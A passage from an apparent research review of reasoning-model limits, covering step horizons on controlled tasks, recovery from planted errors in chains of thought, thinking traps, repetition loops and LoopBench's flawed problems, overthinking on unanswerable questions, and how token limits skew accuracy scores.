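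Chapra and colleagues estimate Claude's 50% horizon on the alliance task at about 4.7 steps by fitting the constant-error formula to all depths at once. On the shortest trials, which had five updates, Claude was right only 35% of the time, while the fitted curve predicts 48%. The true horizon is therefore probably shorter than 4.7 steps, but nobody measured it.

The 35% figure overstates performance because the final question concerns only one pair of agents, and a model can answer it correctly while having much of the network wrong. The researchers compared each written step with the correct one and found that 14.5% of all correct answers across their three tasks came after a wrong step. On the alliance task, 56% of Claude's correct answers came after a wrong step. An audit of 20 such cases found no valid alternative route to the answer, which suggests that most were lucky guesses.

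With 15 updates, Claude failed all 20 trials whether or not it had to restate all the relationships after each update. Numbering a slot for each agent raised its score to 20%, and the researchers can't explain why. They think the task exposes a limit of the architecture, but they didn't test specialized reasoning models, which are the obvious candidates to do better.

### Chains of harder problems

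*R-HORIZON* (2025) uses hard steps with simple links between them. It joins ordinary contest problems so that a number in each problem after the first depends on the previous answer. For instance, if the first answer is 12 and the second problem originally contained the number 20, the new version replaces 20 with v and defines v as the first answer plus 8. The model gets credit only if it solves every problem in the chain.

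If chaining had no effect, the chance of solving a chain would be the product of the chances of solving each problem alone. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of the 2025 AIME problems when given them one at a time, so by this baseline it should have solved about half of all chains of five. It solved 24.6%, which is equivalent to its accuracy per problem falling from 87% to about 76%.

The loss differs between contests. Qwen3-235B solved 69% of chains of five from the 2024 contest, against an expected 72%, but only 29% from the 2025 contest, against an expected 67%. Length can hardly explain this gap, since the two contests have the same format. The 2024 problems had been public for longer, so they may have been in the model's training data. Because v always equals the original number, a memorized answer would still be correct. Shojaee and colleagues suspected something similar because models did worse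 on the 2025 contest, although people did better on it.

Most failures were mistakes within a problem, and relatively few were in the sums that link one problem to the next. Models also used too many tokens on the early problems, and on more than half of the problems they never returned to an earlier one. A wrong answer to the first problem therefore tended to go uncorrected and make the later answers wrong too.

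Training on chains of problems can make a model better at solving them. R-HORIZON reports that a small model distilled from R1 solved 93.6% of single problems from a standard mathematics set but only 11.8% of chains of eight. After reinforcement learning on single problems, it solved 8.4% of the chains. When the training used chains of four instead, that score rose to 50.6%, and the score on single problems hardly changed. At least for this model, the original limit depended heavily on its training and can't have been fixed by its architecture.

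### Why the limits differ so much

Differences between models explain only some of the spread. The same model, DeepSeek-R1, could add up more than 100 numbers in one answer but became unreliable in corridors of about 30 squares. The tasks count steps differently and require the model to track different things.

| Task | One counted step | What the model must keep correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
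| Running sum in one answer (Sinha and colleagues) | A lookup and an addition | One number | GPT-5: 80% at 2,176 steps |
| Variables (Chapra and colleagues) | One change | Seven digits | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 55% at 50 steps |
| Alliances (Chapra and colleagues) | A new link and all that it implies | 45 pairs of agents | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 35% at 5 steps |
| Prolog proofs (Al-Negheimish and colleagues) | Another level of a branching proof | Which conditions are still unproved | GPT-5.5: 67% at depth 20 |
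| Corridors (Monti and colleagues) | One move | A count of identical squares | Decline after 25 to 30 moves |
| Contest problems (*R-HORIZON*) | A whole problem | One number passed along | DeepSeek-R1: 25% at 5 problems |

The most important difference between the tasks is how much work each step involves. A logical chain of 128 steps requires 128 inferences, while a Prolog proof of depth 22 requires thousands. A single new alliance can change the status of many of the 45 pairs. The proofs require the most elementary operations of any task in the table, although their nominal length is among the shortest.

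How easily the model can find its place also matters. In the running sum, each step has its own word, and a single number summarizes all the earlier steps. The squares of a corridor all look alike, so they don't help the model tell where it is. This fits the idea from the previous section that similar items compete for attention, which would also explain why a long chain of differently named propositions is comparatively easy.

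Finally, the tasks differ in how a mistake affects the result. One miscounted square makes a corridor solution wrong, and one false alliance spreads to other pairs, but in a chain where every answer is "true", a model can lose its place completely and still get full marks. The constant-error formula may hold well enough within any one task, but a horizon measured on one task can't be used to predict the horizon on another until researchers count the same operations in both. No group has yet run one current reasoning model through all of these tasks with that kind of count. Doing so would show how much of the disagreement remains.

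## Controlled tests of whether models keep and repair their earlier text

Tasks with a known procedure measure how far a model gets before it makes a mistake, but a reasoning model can still succeed if it repairs its mistakes. To test this, researchers plant an instruction in the prompt or an error in the trace and check what the model does with it later. They know what they planted and where, so they don't have to guess what the model lost.

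### Instructions that have to last through the trace

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added one to three instructions to each of 420 mathematics problems, which ranged from grade-school exercises to AIME questions. A program can check whether a model followed each instruction, such as answering in Chinese, using no commas or ending with a fixed phrase. The model reads the instructions before it starts reasoning and has to apply them in its answer, possibly thousands of tokens later. The best of the 23 open models tested, Qwen3-14B, followed all its instructions on only 50.7% of the problems.

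In all three models the researchers checked, compliance with instructions fell as traces got longer. Difficulty could explain this, since hard problems produce longer traces and models also followed fewer instructions on them. So the researchers lengthened traces artificially, adding the word "Wait" each time a small model distilled from R1 tried to stop reasoning, which made it continue. On the same grade-school problems, the share of instructions it followed fell steadily as the number of additions rose from two to eight.

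They also gave this model more reinforcement learning with different length limits. The model followed all its instructions on 19% of problems when trained with a limit of 1,000 tokens, and on 14% with a limit of 8,000. The difference is only 20 problems, so chance may explain part of it.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a long trace weakens the model's attention to its instructions by putting more distance between them and the answer. To test this, they added "Wait" and a copy of the instructions at the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B then followed all its instructions on 59.3% of problems instead of 43.8%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70% to 64%. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the share of individual instructions followed rose by less than one percentage point, while the share of problems solved fell from 52% to 30%. Distance therefore seems to explain some failures but not most,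 since Qwen3-32B still broke at least one instruction on 41% of problems.

Some failures can't be due to forgetting. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, gave six open models instructions that applied either to the answer or to the reasoning trace. On average, the models complied 57.3% of the time in the answer and 15.6% in the trace. None ever wrote a trace in capital letters or in JSON, a structured data format, when told to. In one example, the prompt limits R1's reasoning to fewer than five words, and R1 begins by restating that limit in a sentence of more than five words, so it hasn't forgotten the instruction. More likely, training has given the model a fixed style of reasoning that instructions barely change.

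Both benchmarks mostly test formatting, which doesn't affect the solution. In the delivery example, by contrast, the pharmacy's deadline matters each time the model reorders the stops, so there is a reason to mention it again. These results may therefore overstate how often models lose conditions that are part of the problem.

### Edits to a correct trace

To test repair, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, started with traces that had led to correct answers. They cut each trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, edited the text before the cut, and had the same model continue from there. They used seven kinds of edit:

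- adding a reasonable next step written by another model
- paraphrasing everything the model had written so far
- filling the last step with random characters
- replacing the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- inserting a false mathematical statement
- replacing the last step with the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic

The problems came from mathematics, science and logic. Nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters wrote eight continuations for each edited trace, almost three million in all. On the main measure, a model recovered if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer.

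By this measure, most models recovered almost every time, even from wrong steps. In one problem, the researchers planted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the question and set up the correct equation. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often. When the researchers planted up to five wrong steps, with some reasoning in between, most models' recovery rates fell only gradually, and the two strongest models stayed above 99%.

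Recovering from a wrong step took fairly little extra text. Eight of the nine models wrote 9% to 32% more than in their original traces. After a Wikipedia paragraph was inserted, they wrote 53% to 665% more. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much as in its original traces even when the added step came from the harmless category, so most of its extra text was probably unrelated to repair.

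Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, although it was meant to keep the content the same. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. Paraphrasing cut this to about 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style. Seven of the nine models then wrote shorter traces. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt help models recover.

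A second test partly supports this. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after the opening of an unrelated trace raised the recovery rate by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on the edit's position. Adding it after a wrong step raised the rate by less than one point, but there was little room for improvement.

These recovery rates come from favorable conditions. The tests used only problems that all the models had already solved, and every edit except the paraphrase left the model's earlier correct steps in place for it to return to.

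### Wrong beginnings

Models recover much less well when the planted text comes first. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, put an unhelpful passage at the start of the trace and let the model continue. The passage was empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated or slightly altered question, or an attempt that ended in a wrong answer. When asked to judge such passages, the larger models recognized unrelated reasoning almost perfectly but were poor at spotting wrong solutions. When the passages were in the models' own traces, accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

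Larger models were also worse at recovering from short unrelated passages. When the trace began with the first tenth of a trace about another question, the smallest of the tested models distilled from R1 answered correctly 1.3 times as often as the largest. The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures and found that it had continued the unrelated reasoning in 28 of them. It reconsidered at least once in 29 of the 30, but only to check steps within that reasoning. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after wrong solutions and full-length reasoning about the altered question, but even then accuracy reached only about half its normal level.

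Von Recum's group also inserted the openings of unrelated traces, and most of their models recovered. Their models had already restated the problem and begun solving it, which may have made the interruption easier to recognize. The problems were also easier for the models.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied how much depends on a trace's first step, which they defined as everything before the first "Alternatively". They had a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 answer AIME questions right after this step and again at the end of the full trace. When the early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average. The gap appeared on both easier and harder questions. But an early wrong answer may only mean that the model hadn't yet done enough reasoning, so the gap doesn't prove that the model kept an earlier mistake.

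In their next, more direct experiment, they took the model's final write-up of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and started a new trace with the rest. In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. The model got 94.8% right with the correct version and 28.5% with the altered one. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%, even though it wrote about 8,000 more tokens in both cases.

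Changing one number did far more harm than inserting a Wikipedia paragraph, even though it is a much smaller edit. The altered solution looked finished, and almost everything in it was correct. A model may need to redo the calculation to find the wrong number, but it can recognize an unrelated paragraph by comparing it with the question.

Stronger models may recover better from a wrong first step. Liao and colleagues also built a test of 53 contest questions, each paired with a wrong first step from which two smaller models had failed to recover. Seven of eight open models scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower with the wrong step than with the question alone, a difference of two to six questions. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, showed no drop. But even this model, which scored highest, solved only 47% of the questions, so the others had few correct answers to lose.

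### Thinking traps and restarts

In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes that models make on their own early in their reasoning and then build on. They define a trap as the earliest passage containing a wrong assumption, an unjustified leap or a bad simplification that severely restricts the reasoning after it. Small arithmetic slips don't count. In one geometry problem, the model assumed that the corners of a polygon lay on a circle, and everything it wrote afterwards depended on that assumption.

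Another language model, GLM-4.7, read each trace and marked any trap, as well as later passages where the model that wrote it questioned the assumption, checked it or tried another method. GLM-4.7 found traps in 89% of 484 wrong solutions by four models, ranging from 93% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest. Two people checked 100 of its labels and agreed with 93%. The 89% figure is not very surprising, because most wrong solutions contain a first serious mistake, and GLM-4.7 had the correct answer and instructions to look for such a mistake.

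The restart experiment provides better evidence that the mistake itself makes the model less likely to reach the right answer. The researchers cut failed traces at different places, had the model continue from each cut, and measured how often it answered correctly.

| Model size (parameters) | Cut before the trap | Cut at a later attempt at repair | Cut at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
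| 8 billion | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| 20 billion | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Restarting the 20-billion-parameter model without the wrong assumption more than doubled its chance of success compared with letting it try again to repair the mistake, as one would expect if the model treats its earlier text as settled. But more than 80% of the restarts still failed. In many of these cases, the problem was probably too hard for the model, or it made the same mistake again.

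Chen and colleagues then trained a small model to predict where the trap is and how likely the reasoning model is to escape it. If escape looks likely, their system leaves the trace alone. Otherwise it cuts the trace before the trap and restarts, and in the worst cases it also raises the temperature or adds a request to rethink the problem. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy across five benchmarks from 64.5%, the average of four ordinary attempts, to 69.1%. The 4- and 20-billion-parameter models gained less than two points each, and the 120-billion-parameter model lost 1.4 points. The system used 31% more tokens than the ordinary attempts.

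Locating the trap works somewhat better than cutting at a fixed point, such as halfway through. On four of the benchmarks, the system raised the accuracy of the 4- and 20-billion-parameter models by about 2.4 points each, while cutting at a fixed point gained at most 1.6 points for the larger model and almost nothing for the smaller.

Restarting can help only if the next attempt goes differently. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, studied how soon repeated attempts become alike. Their agent, built on Llama-3.1-70B, searched for facts to answer 100 questions and attempted each question ten times. They compared the model's internal states at the fourth step across attempts at the same question. The more similar these states were, the less the attempts later varied in length, with a correlation of −0.35.

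Despite its title, the study doesn't show agents sticking to a wrong hypothesis. Its measure can show that an agent has settled on an approach, but not whether the approach is wrong. The agent's internal states were about as similar when it kept giving the same wrong answer as when it was right, and Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they never observed an agent rejecting a correction. Attempts that retrieved similar text also had similar internal states, and the correlation disappeared once they adjusted for the full retrieved text. It was also absent on hard questions.

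### Are planted errors easier to notice?

The experiments so far seem to conflict. Models repair wrong steps that researchers insert into their traces, but often fail to escape their own wrong assumptions. One explanation is that a model treats text as more reliable when it appears to be its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. For example, a model may stop without correcting "1 + 1 is 3" in its own answer, but it corrects the same error in a user's message.

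Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own answer instead of the user's message. For example, a drop from 80% to 28% is a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%, so the models were often able to correct their own errors but didn't do so without the added word.

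Tsui attributes this to training data. In most of the ordinary training sets examined, at least half of the examples contain no words such as "wait" or "however", while typical examples in two large collections of reasoning traces contain 30 to 170 of them. Training on 5,306 examples of error correction cut the blind spot by 76%. But the test can't fully separate the effect of authorship from that of turn-taking, because a model is expected to reply to a user's message but can end its own answer without adding anything.

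Reasoning models have learned to check their own text, so this blind spot may be much smaller in them. Von Recum's group also edited traces at the 30% mark and had a different model continue them. QwQ-32B recovered 99% of the time from its own edited traces and 97% of the time from those of the smallest model. The smallest model recovered 65% of the time from its own and 67% of the time from QwQ-32B's. Recovery depended much more on which model was continuing than on which had written the earlier text.

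But all these errors came from someone else, even when they appeared in the model's answer. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. For real mistakes, the apparent author matters much less than whether the model can tell that the step is wrong. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a new session so that it treats the work as someone else's. Tsui's result is a reason for caution about this proposal, because a new session changes how the text is presented but not what the model knows.

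Planted errors are probably easier to notice, on average, than a model's own mistakes. Researchers often plant them in problems that the model can solve, and many look out of place, such as random characters or a change of topic. A model's own mistakes are text to which it assigned a high probability. But some planted errors are hard to notice, such as the altered solutions in Liao's experiment.

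How the researchers chose their examples also exaggerates the contrast. Von Recum's group started with solved problems, while Chen's group restarted failed traces, so Chen's sample leaves out mistakes that models had already repaired. Chen's full dataset suggests that such repairs are common on easier problems. It includes 200 problems that three of the four models solved, so at most 200 of the traces for these problems can be wrong. GLM-4.7 found traps in 313 of these problems' traces. So in at least 113 traces, a model made a serious mistake, corrected it and reached the right answer.

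A fairer comparison would use problems that a model solves about half the time. At the same points in the model's traces, researchers could insert either wrong steps that it often writes itself or equally plausible wrong steps that it rarely writes. If the model recovered less often from the wrong steps it often writes, that would be good evidence that models have particular trouble with their own mistakes.

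## Measurements of repetition loops and reasoning that never ends

Verbatim repetition is the easiest breakdown to count, because a program can find it without understanding the problem. Even so, published rates vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about how much repetition counts as a loop.

### How the count depends on the rule

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues ran two detectors on the same 400 outputs from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Their own detector counts a loop when a passage of 5 to 40 tokens occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the output, or when four consecutive lines have the same content. It found 74 loops. A detector from the company Liquid AI, which checks for repeated spans of text, found 181.

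Both numbers are imperfect estimates. People judged 81 outputs without knowing which ones the first detector had flagged as loops. They rejected about 12% of the loops it had flagged and found that it had missed about 18% of the real ones.

Some loops contain no long passage that repeats exactly. Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, to list the 88 constellations. In one output, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the other 41 were all "Volans". Pipis and colleagues' rule requires 20 copies of an identical 30-unit run, so it would miss this loop because each entry had a new number.

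*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a trace as looping only if it repeats itself and reaches the token limit. A trace in which the model repeats a paragraph ten times and then recovers doesn't count. Traces in which the model reconsiders excessively without repeating its wording go into a separate category.

### LoopBench

Duan and colleagues built the most detailed test, LoopBench, from problems they chose to provoke loops. GPT-5 wrote all 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require arithmetic to hundreds of decimal places: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, shortest paths through grids with obstacles, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. Every problem comes with an instruction to write out each step.

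A numerical loop is a repeating run of digits more than 500 tokens long. A statement loop is a group of sentences that recurs more than a set number of times. The table shows the share of problems on which selected models looped. The open models ran at temperature 0.6 with a mild penalty on repeated tokens, and the commercial ones ran at their default settings.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total on LoopBench | Total on AIME 2025 |
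|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.9% | 12.0% | 41.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0% |

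No model looped on more than 10% of the AIME 2025 problems (three of 30). On 200 graduate-level questions from many subjects, the highest rate was 7.5%. The LoopBench rates therefore measure behavior on problems that are unusually likely to cause loops, and they can't serve as estimates for ordinary use. Google and Anthropic have also replaced the two commercial models in the table.

Numerical loops are about as common in ordinary models as in reasoning models, but statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models. No ordinary open model had a statement-loop rate above 3%.

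Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and a model's size or whether it was trained by distillation, but their results suggest that some groups of models loop more than others. The four older models distilled from R1 had statement-loop rates between 25% and 45%, while no other reasoning model exceeded 13.4%. A newer distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had a rate of only 6.3%, so distillation doesn't always cause heavy looping. Unlike Duan and colleagues, Pipis and colleagues found that larger models tend to loop less.

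Duan's group also reports that more random sampling reduces looping, and it did for most models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 92% of problems at temperature 0.1 and on 19% at temperature 1. But Phi-4-reasoning's rate of numerical loops rose from 20% to 39% over the same range. The researchers changed two other sampling settings along with temperature, so the comparison doesn't isolate temperature's effect.

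### Faulty problems in the benchmark

Some LoopBench problems are flawed. Duan and colleagues chose the 500-token threshold because no problem was supposed to require more than 500 digits, but one asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a correct answer from a model that uses one token per digit would be recorded as a numerical loop.

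At least three of the published examples have no solution. In one, the task is to find a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9). Every move changes the sum of the coordinates by one. Apart from the start and the goal, every point whose sum is divisible by 3 is blocked, so no path can get past a sum of 2.

Another puzzle requires a Tower of Hanoi solution in which the first two disks each move exactly once. This is impossible because the smaller of two neighboring disks always has to move at least twice, once to get out of the way and once to get back on top. In a third puzzle, sixteen numbers sit on the corners of a four-dimensional cube. It has no solution because the numbers would have to add up to 272 to meet the condition on opposite corners and 136 to meet the condition on the faces. Phi-4-reasoning-plus ended its attempt at this puzzle by writing "Opposite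 vertices" over and over.

Nobody has reported how many of the 700 problems have such faults, so it is unclear how much of LoopBench's totals reflects models losing control of long but possible tasks and how much reflects their reactions to impossible ones.

### From impasse to loop

Duan and colleagues trace a typical statement loop back to an impasse, a point where the model can't find a solution but keeps looking for one. In their example, Qwen3-32B was solving a puzzle about twelve people, each of whom either lies or tells the truth. It found two consistent assignments, one with five truth-tellers and one with four, and both are correct. But it treated the puzzle as having only one solution, so it concluded that it must have made a mistake and looked for another approach. It soon wrote the same paragraph again and kept repeating it.

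Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping and 50 non-looping traces, and found that words such as "But" and "Wait" were most frequent, and the model's attention to them highest, shortly before a loop like this began. They conclude that the words draw attention away from the rest of the trace and drive the model into the loop. The comparison doesn't establish that the words cause the loop, because a stuck model would probably write "Wait" more often whatever the cause.

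To show that meaning starts to repeat before wording does, the researchers averaged the model's internal state over each sentence and sorted the sentences of a trace into 200 groups by the similarity of these averages. Before the verbatim loop began, the trace was already cycling through the same few groups, though the sentences were worded differently.

Once the wording repeats, the model becomes almost certain of each next token, so its entropy (how widely it spreads probability over the possible tokens) falls almost to zero. Its internal states become nearly identical from one cycle to the next. Most of its attention goes to the opening tokens of the text and to the latest 128 tokens or so. This attention pattern is common in normal writing, but in a loop the latest tokens are all copies, which feeds the self-reinforcement already known from ordinary language models.

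Models usually enter numerical loops without expressing doubt. Many of the arithmetic tasks produce repeating digits, and the model may continue with the wrong cycle. For example, the decimal expansion of 1/193 repeats every 192 digits. In one trace, gpt-oss-20B reached step 192 of the long division and correctly noted that the remainder had returned to 1. When it then wrote out the full expansion, it began repeating a much shorter cycle of wrong digits.

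The detailed analysis of internal states comes mainly from two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. Both looped on tasks designed to cause looping, so the sequence may differ when a model gets stuck in ordinary work.

### Predicting a loop

Duan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect looping from a model's internal states. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the internal state by a fixed weight and compares the sum with a threshold. For most models, the classifiers separated looping from normal text with about 99% accuracy. The lowest accuracy was 96%, for numerical loops in a model based on Llama. The finding is useful for understanding the models but has limited practical value, because once a model is looping, a program could detect the repetition from the text alone.

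Predicting a loop before the wording repeats is harder. The early-warning method gives each sentence a score xᵢ from the classifier and keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score of normal text, so S grows only when scores are above average. The method raises an alarm when S has exceeded a threshold for several sentences in a row. For example, with r = 1, a threshold of 3 and two sentences required, the scores 0, 3, 3, 3 give S values of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which raises the alarm at the fourth sentence.

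Across eight models, the method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before verbatim repetition began. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of the traces that never looped. That rate, which Duan and colleagues call low, would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where loops are rare. For Phi-4-reasoning, the method caught 74% of loops and raised false alarms on 28% of normal traces. If 50 of 1,000 traces were going to loop, it would catch 37 of them and raise 266 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be real.

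To break the loops, the researchers inserted a sentence telling the model to conclude and give its answer. When they waited until sentences had repeated three times, models ended their reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 58% to 82% of cases. Acting on the early warning instead raised these rates by 2 to 8 percentage points, or one to four of the 50 cases per model. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were right.

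### Cutting out the repetition

Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, measured how much of a trace is repetition. They split traces into chunks at blank lines and used a separate model to turn each chunk into a vector representing its meaning. They counted a chunk as "word salad" if its similarity to any earlier chunk was at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. This rule catches repeats with small changes in wording but probably misses looser paraphrases. It also counts a useful restatement of an equation as waste.

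At temperature 0, three small models distilled from R1 answered GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with 57% to 63% of their tokens in repeated chunks. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's share of repeated chunks from 73% to 25% on these questions and from 52% to 11% on AIME 2025.

Xie and colleagues conclude that a model rarely escapes once it starts repeating itself, but their measurements support this at temperature 0 and not at 0.6. At temperature 0, after the 7-billion-parameter model had produced several repeated chunks in a row, 82% to 98% of the remaining chunks were repeats, depending on the benchmark. At 0.6, only 14% were repeats on AIME 2025 and 22% on a standard mathematics set, so the model must usually have gone back to writing something new.

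Their repair has three steps:

- A linear classifier reads the model's internal state at the blank line after each chunk.
- If it flags two chunks in a row, the software cuts the trace at that point.
- The software then adds a short prompt to continue, and the model gets a fixed number of further tokens in which to finish.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was 90% to 94% accurate at temperature 0, but only 78% on AIME 2025 at temperature 0.6. Xie and colleagues take its success as a sign that models are "self-aware" of being stuck. A more modest reading is that repeated text leaves a recognizable pattern in a model's internal states. Models may not use this pattern, and they evidently didn't use it to stop.

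At temperature 0, the repair shortened outputs by 25% to 57%. Accuracy stayed within about 1.2 percentage points of the original, except for a 2.5-point drop for the 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond. At temperature 0.6, the repair shortened outputs by at most 27%.

The prompt to continue is essential because the detector also cuts traces that would have recovered. When the researchers cut traces on grade-school problems at temperature 0.6 without continuing them, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 78.2%, so on roughly one problem in nine the detector had interrupted a trace that would have reached the right answer. Prompting the model to continue brought accuracy back to 89.7%.

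The repair saves computation but solves few additional problems, which suggests that loops were not the main obstacle to right answers. This fits the idea that a model often loops because it is already stuck. Some traces also fell into a new loop after the cut.

### Traces that run on without repeating

Removing verbatim loops doesn't guarantee that a model will finish. Of the 400 Qwen3.5-4B outputs that Lazaridis and colleagues examined, 95 ended on their own and 305 ran to the token limit. The more sensitive detector found only 181 loops, so at least 124 of the unfinished outputs contained no loop that it detected. The prompts came from a collection meant for training models not to loop, so these rates too are higher than in ordinary use.

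The researchers then trained the model to avoid repetition, using a method from Liquid AI. After this training, both detectors found no loops, but only 189 of the 400 outputs ended on their own. Of the 181 outputs that had originally contained loops, 113 still ran to the limit.

Larger Gemma 4 models could loop without repeating text verbatim. When asked for facts they couldn't recall, such as the title of a television episode, they proposed an answer, rejected it, said they would start over and proposed it again in different words, for thousands of tokens. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that suppressing repetition can't help here because it doesn't supply the missing fact.

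A similar thing happens when the question lacks necessary information. For *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) made 582 grade-school problems unanswerable by removing one number from each. They also wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, paired 300 simple stories with questions about something else, and removed a condition from 58 harder mathematics problems. The table shows the average response length on the grade-school problems, before and after the removal, and how often the model recognized that it couldn't answer.

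| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Recognized the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 47% |
| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 56% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 17% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a problem was missing a number. R1 did even worse on formulas with undefined variables, which should be easy to recognize as unanswerable. It wrote an average of 4,757 tokens about questions like the value of ln(a + b), and recognized that they were unanswerable in only 6% of cases. When asked for the value of a, it reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

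Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often notice the gap early but don't act on it. They return to the question, guess what the user might have meant, doubt the guess and start again. The researchers attribute this to training that doesn't reward stopping early. Training almost entirely on solvable problems also does little to teach a model that "this can't be answered" may be the right answer. This may also explain the loop in the truth-teller puzzle, where the model couldn't accept that the puzzle had two solutions.

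The contrast with ordinary models is smaller than it first appears. GPT-4o gave short answers but still missed the gap more than half the time, and o1 did better than GPT-4o despite reasoning for longer. All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025. Most of their responses eventually ended, so the experiment measures wasted reasoning more than endless reasoning.

### Problems beyond a model's ability

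A question can also be complete and solvable but too hard for the model. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested four open reasoning models on about 120 contest problems. When a model got a question wrong, its output had run past a limit of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens in 97% to 100% of cases. They see this as a sign that most wrong answers come from models struggling with a hard problem until they reach the token limit.

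The limits are too low to support that conclusion. The models can write at least 32,000 tokens, and long traces are normal on contest problems. The 7-billion-parameter model that Xie and colleagues tested averaged about 15,300 tokens per AIME 2025 problem. To show that failed attempts are especially likely to run on, Zhang and colleagues would also need the overrun rate for problems the models solved.

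They have stronger evidence that failure is predictable. They counted confident phrases such as "I think it's correct" and uncertain ones such as "I'm not 100% sure". When most of these phrases near the end of a trace were uncertain, the final answer was always wrong. When most were confident, it was right 80% to 98% of the time.

A linear classifier could predict failure from the model's internal state before the model had written anything. It was 97% to 99% accurate on a mixture of mathematics problems, but part of that accuracy may come from telling easy problems from hard ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested it only on grade-school problems, accuracy fell to between 70% and 89%.

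They used these signals to stop unpromising attempts and have the model outline an approach in a few steps instead. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the better of their two methods for each model cut the tokens spent on failed questions by 63% to 94%, and overall accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. As with Word Salad Chopper, the benefit is that the model uses fewer tokens, so the user learns sooner that it hasn't solved the problem.

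### How token limits distort accuracy scores

Most benchmarks mark an unfinished answer as wrong, so a score depends on two different things:

accuracy = share of answers finished × accuracy among finished answers

Suppose that model A finishes 95% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, while model B finishes 70% and gets 90% of those right. With unfinished answers counted as wrong, A scores 76% and B scores 63%. These scores don't show that B is worse at mathematics, because a higher token limit could reverse the order.

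Leaving out the unfinished answers would give B a score of 90%, but B probably failed to finish mainly on the hardest questions, so this figure is too high. The small-model results on logical chains in the section on controlled tasks have this flaw.

A length limit can also penalize a model for its style. Lazaridis and colleagues dropped a widely used multiple-choice test from their comparison because it allowed only very short answers. Their models tended to explain before choosing, so the software cut them off before they gave an answer.

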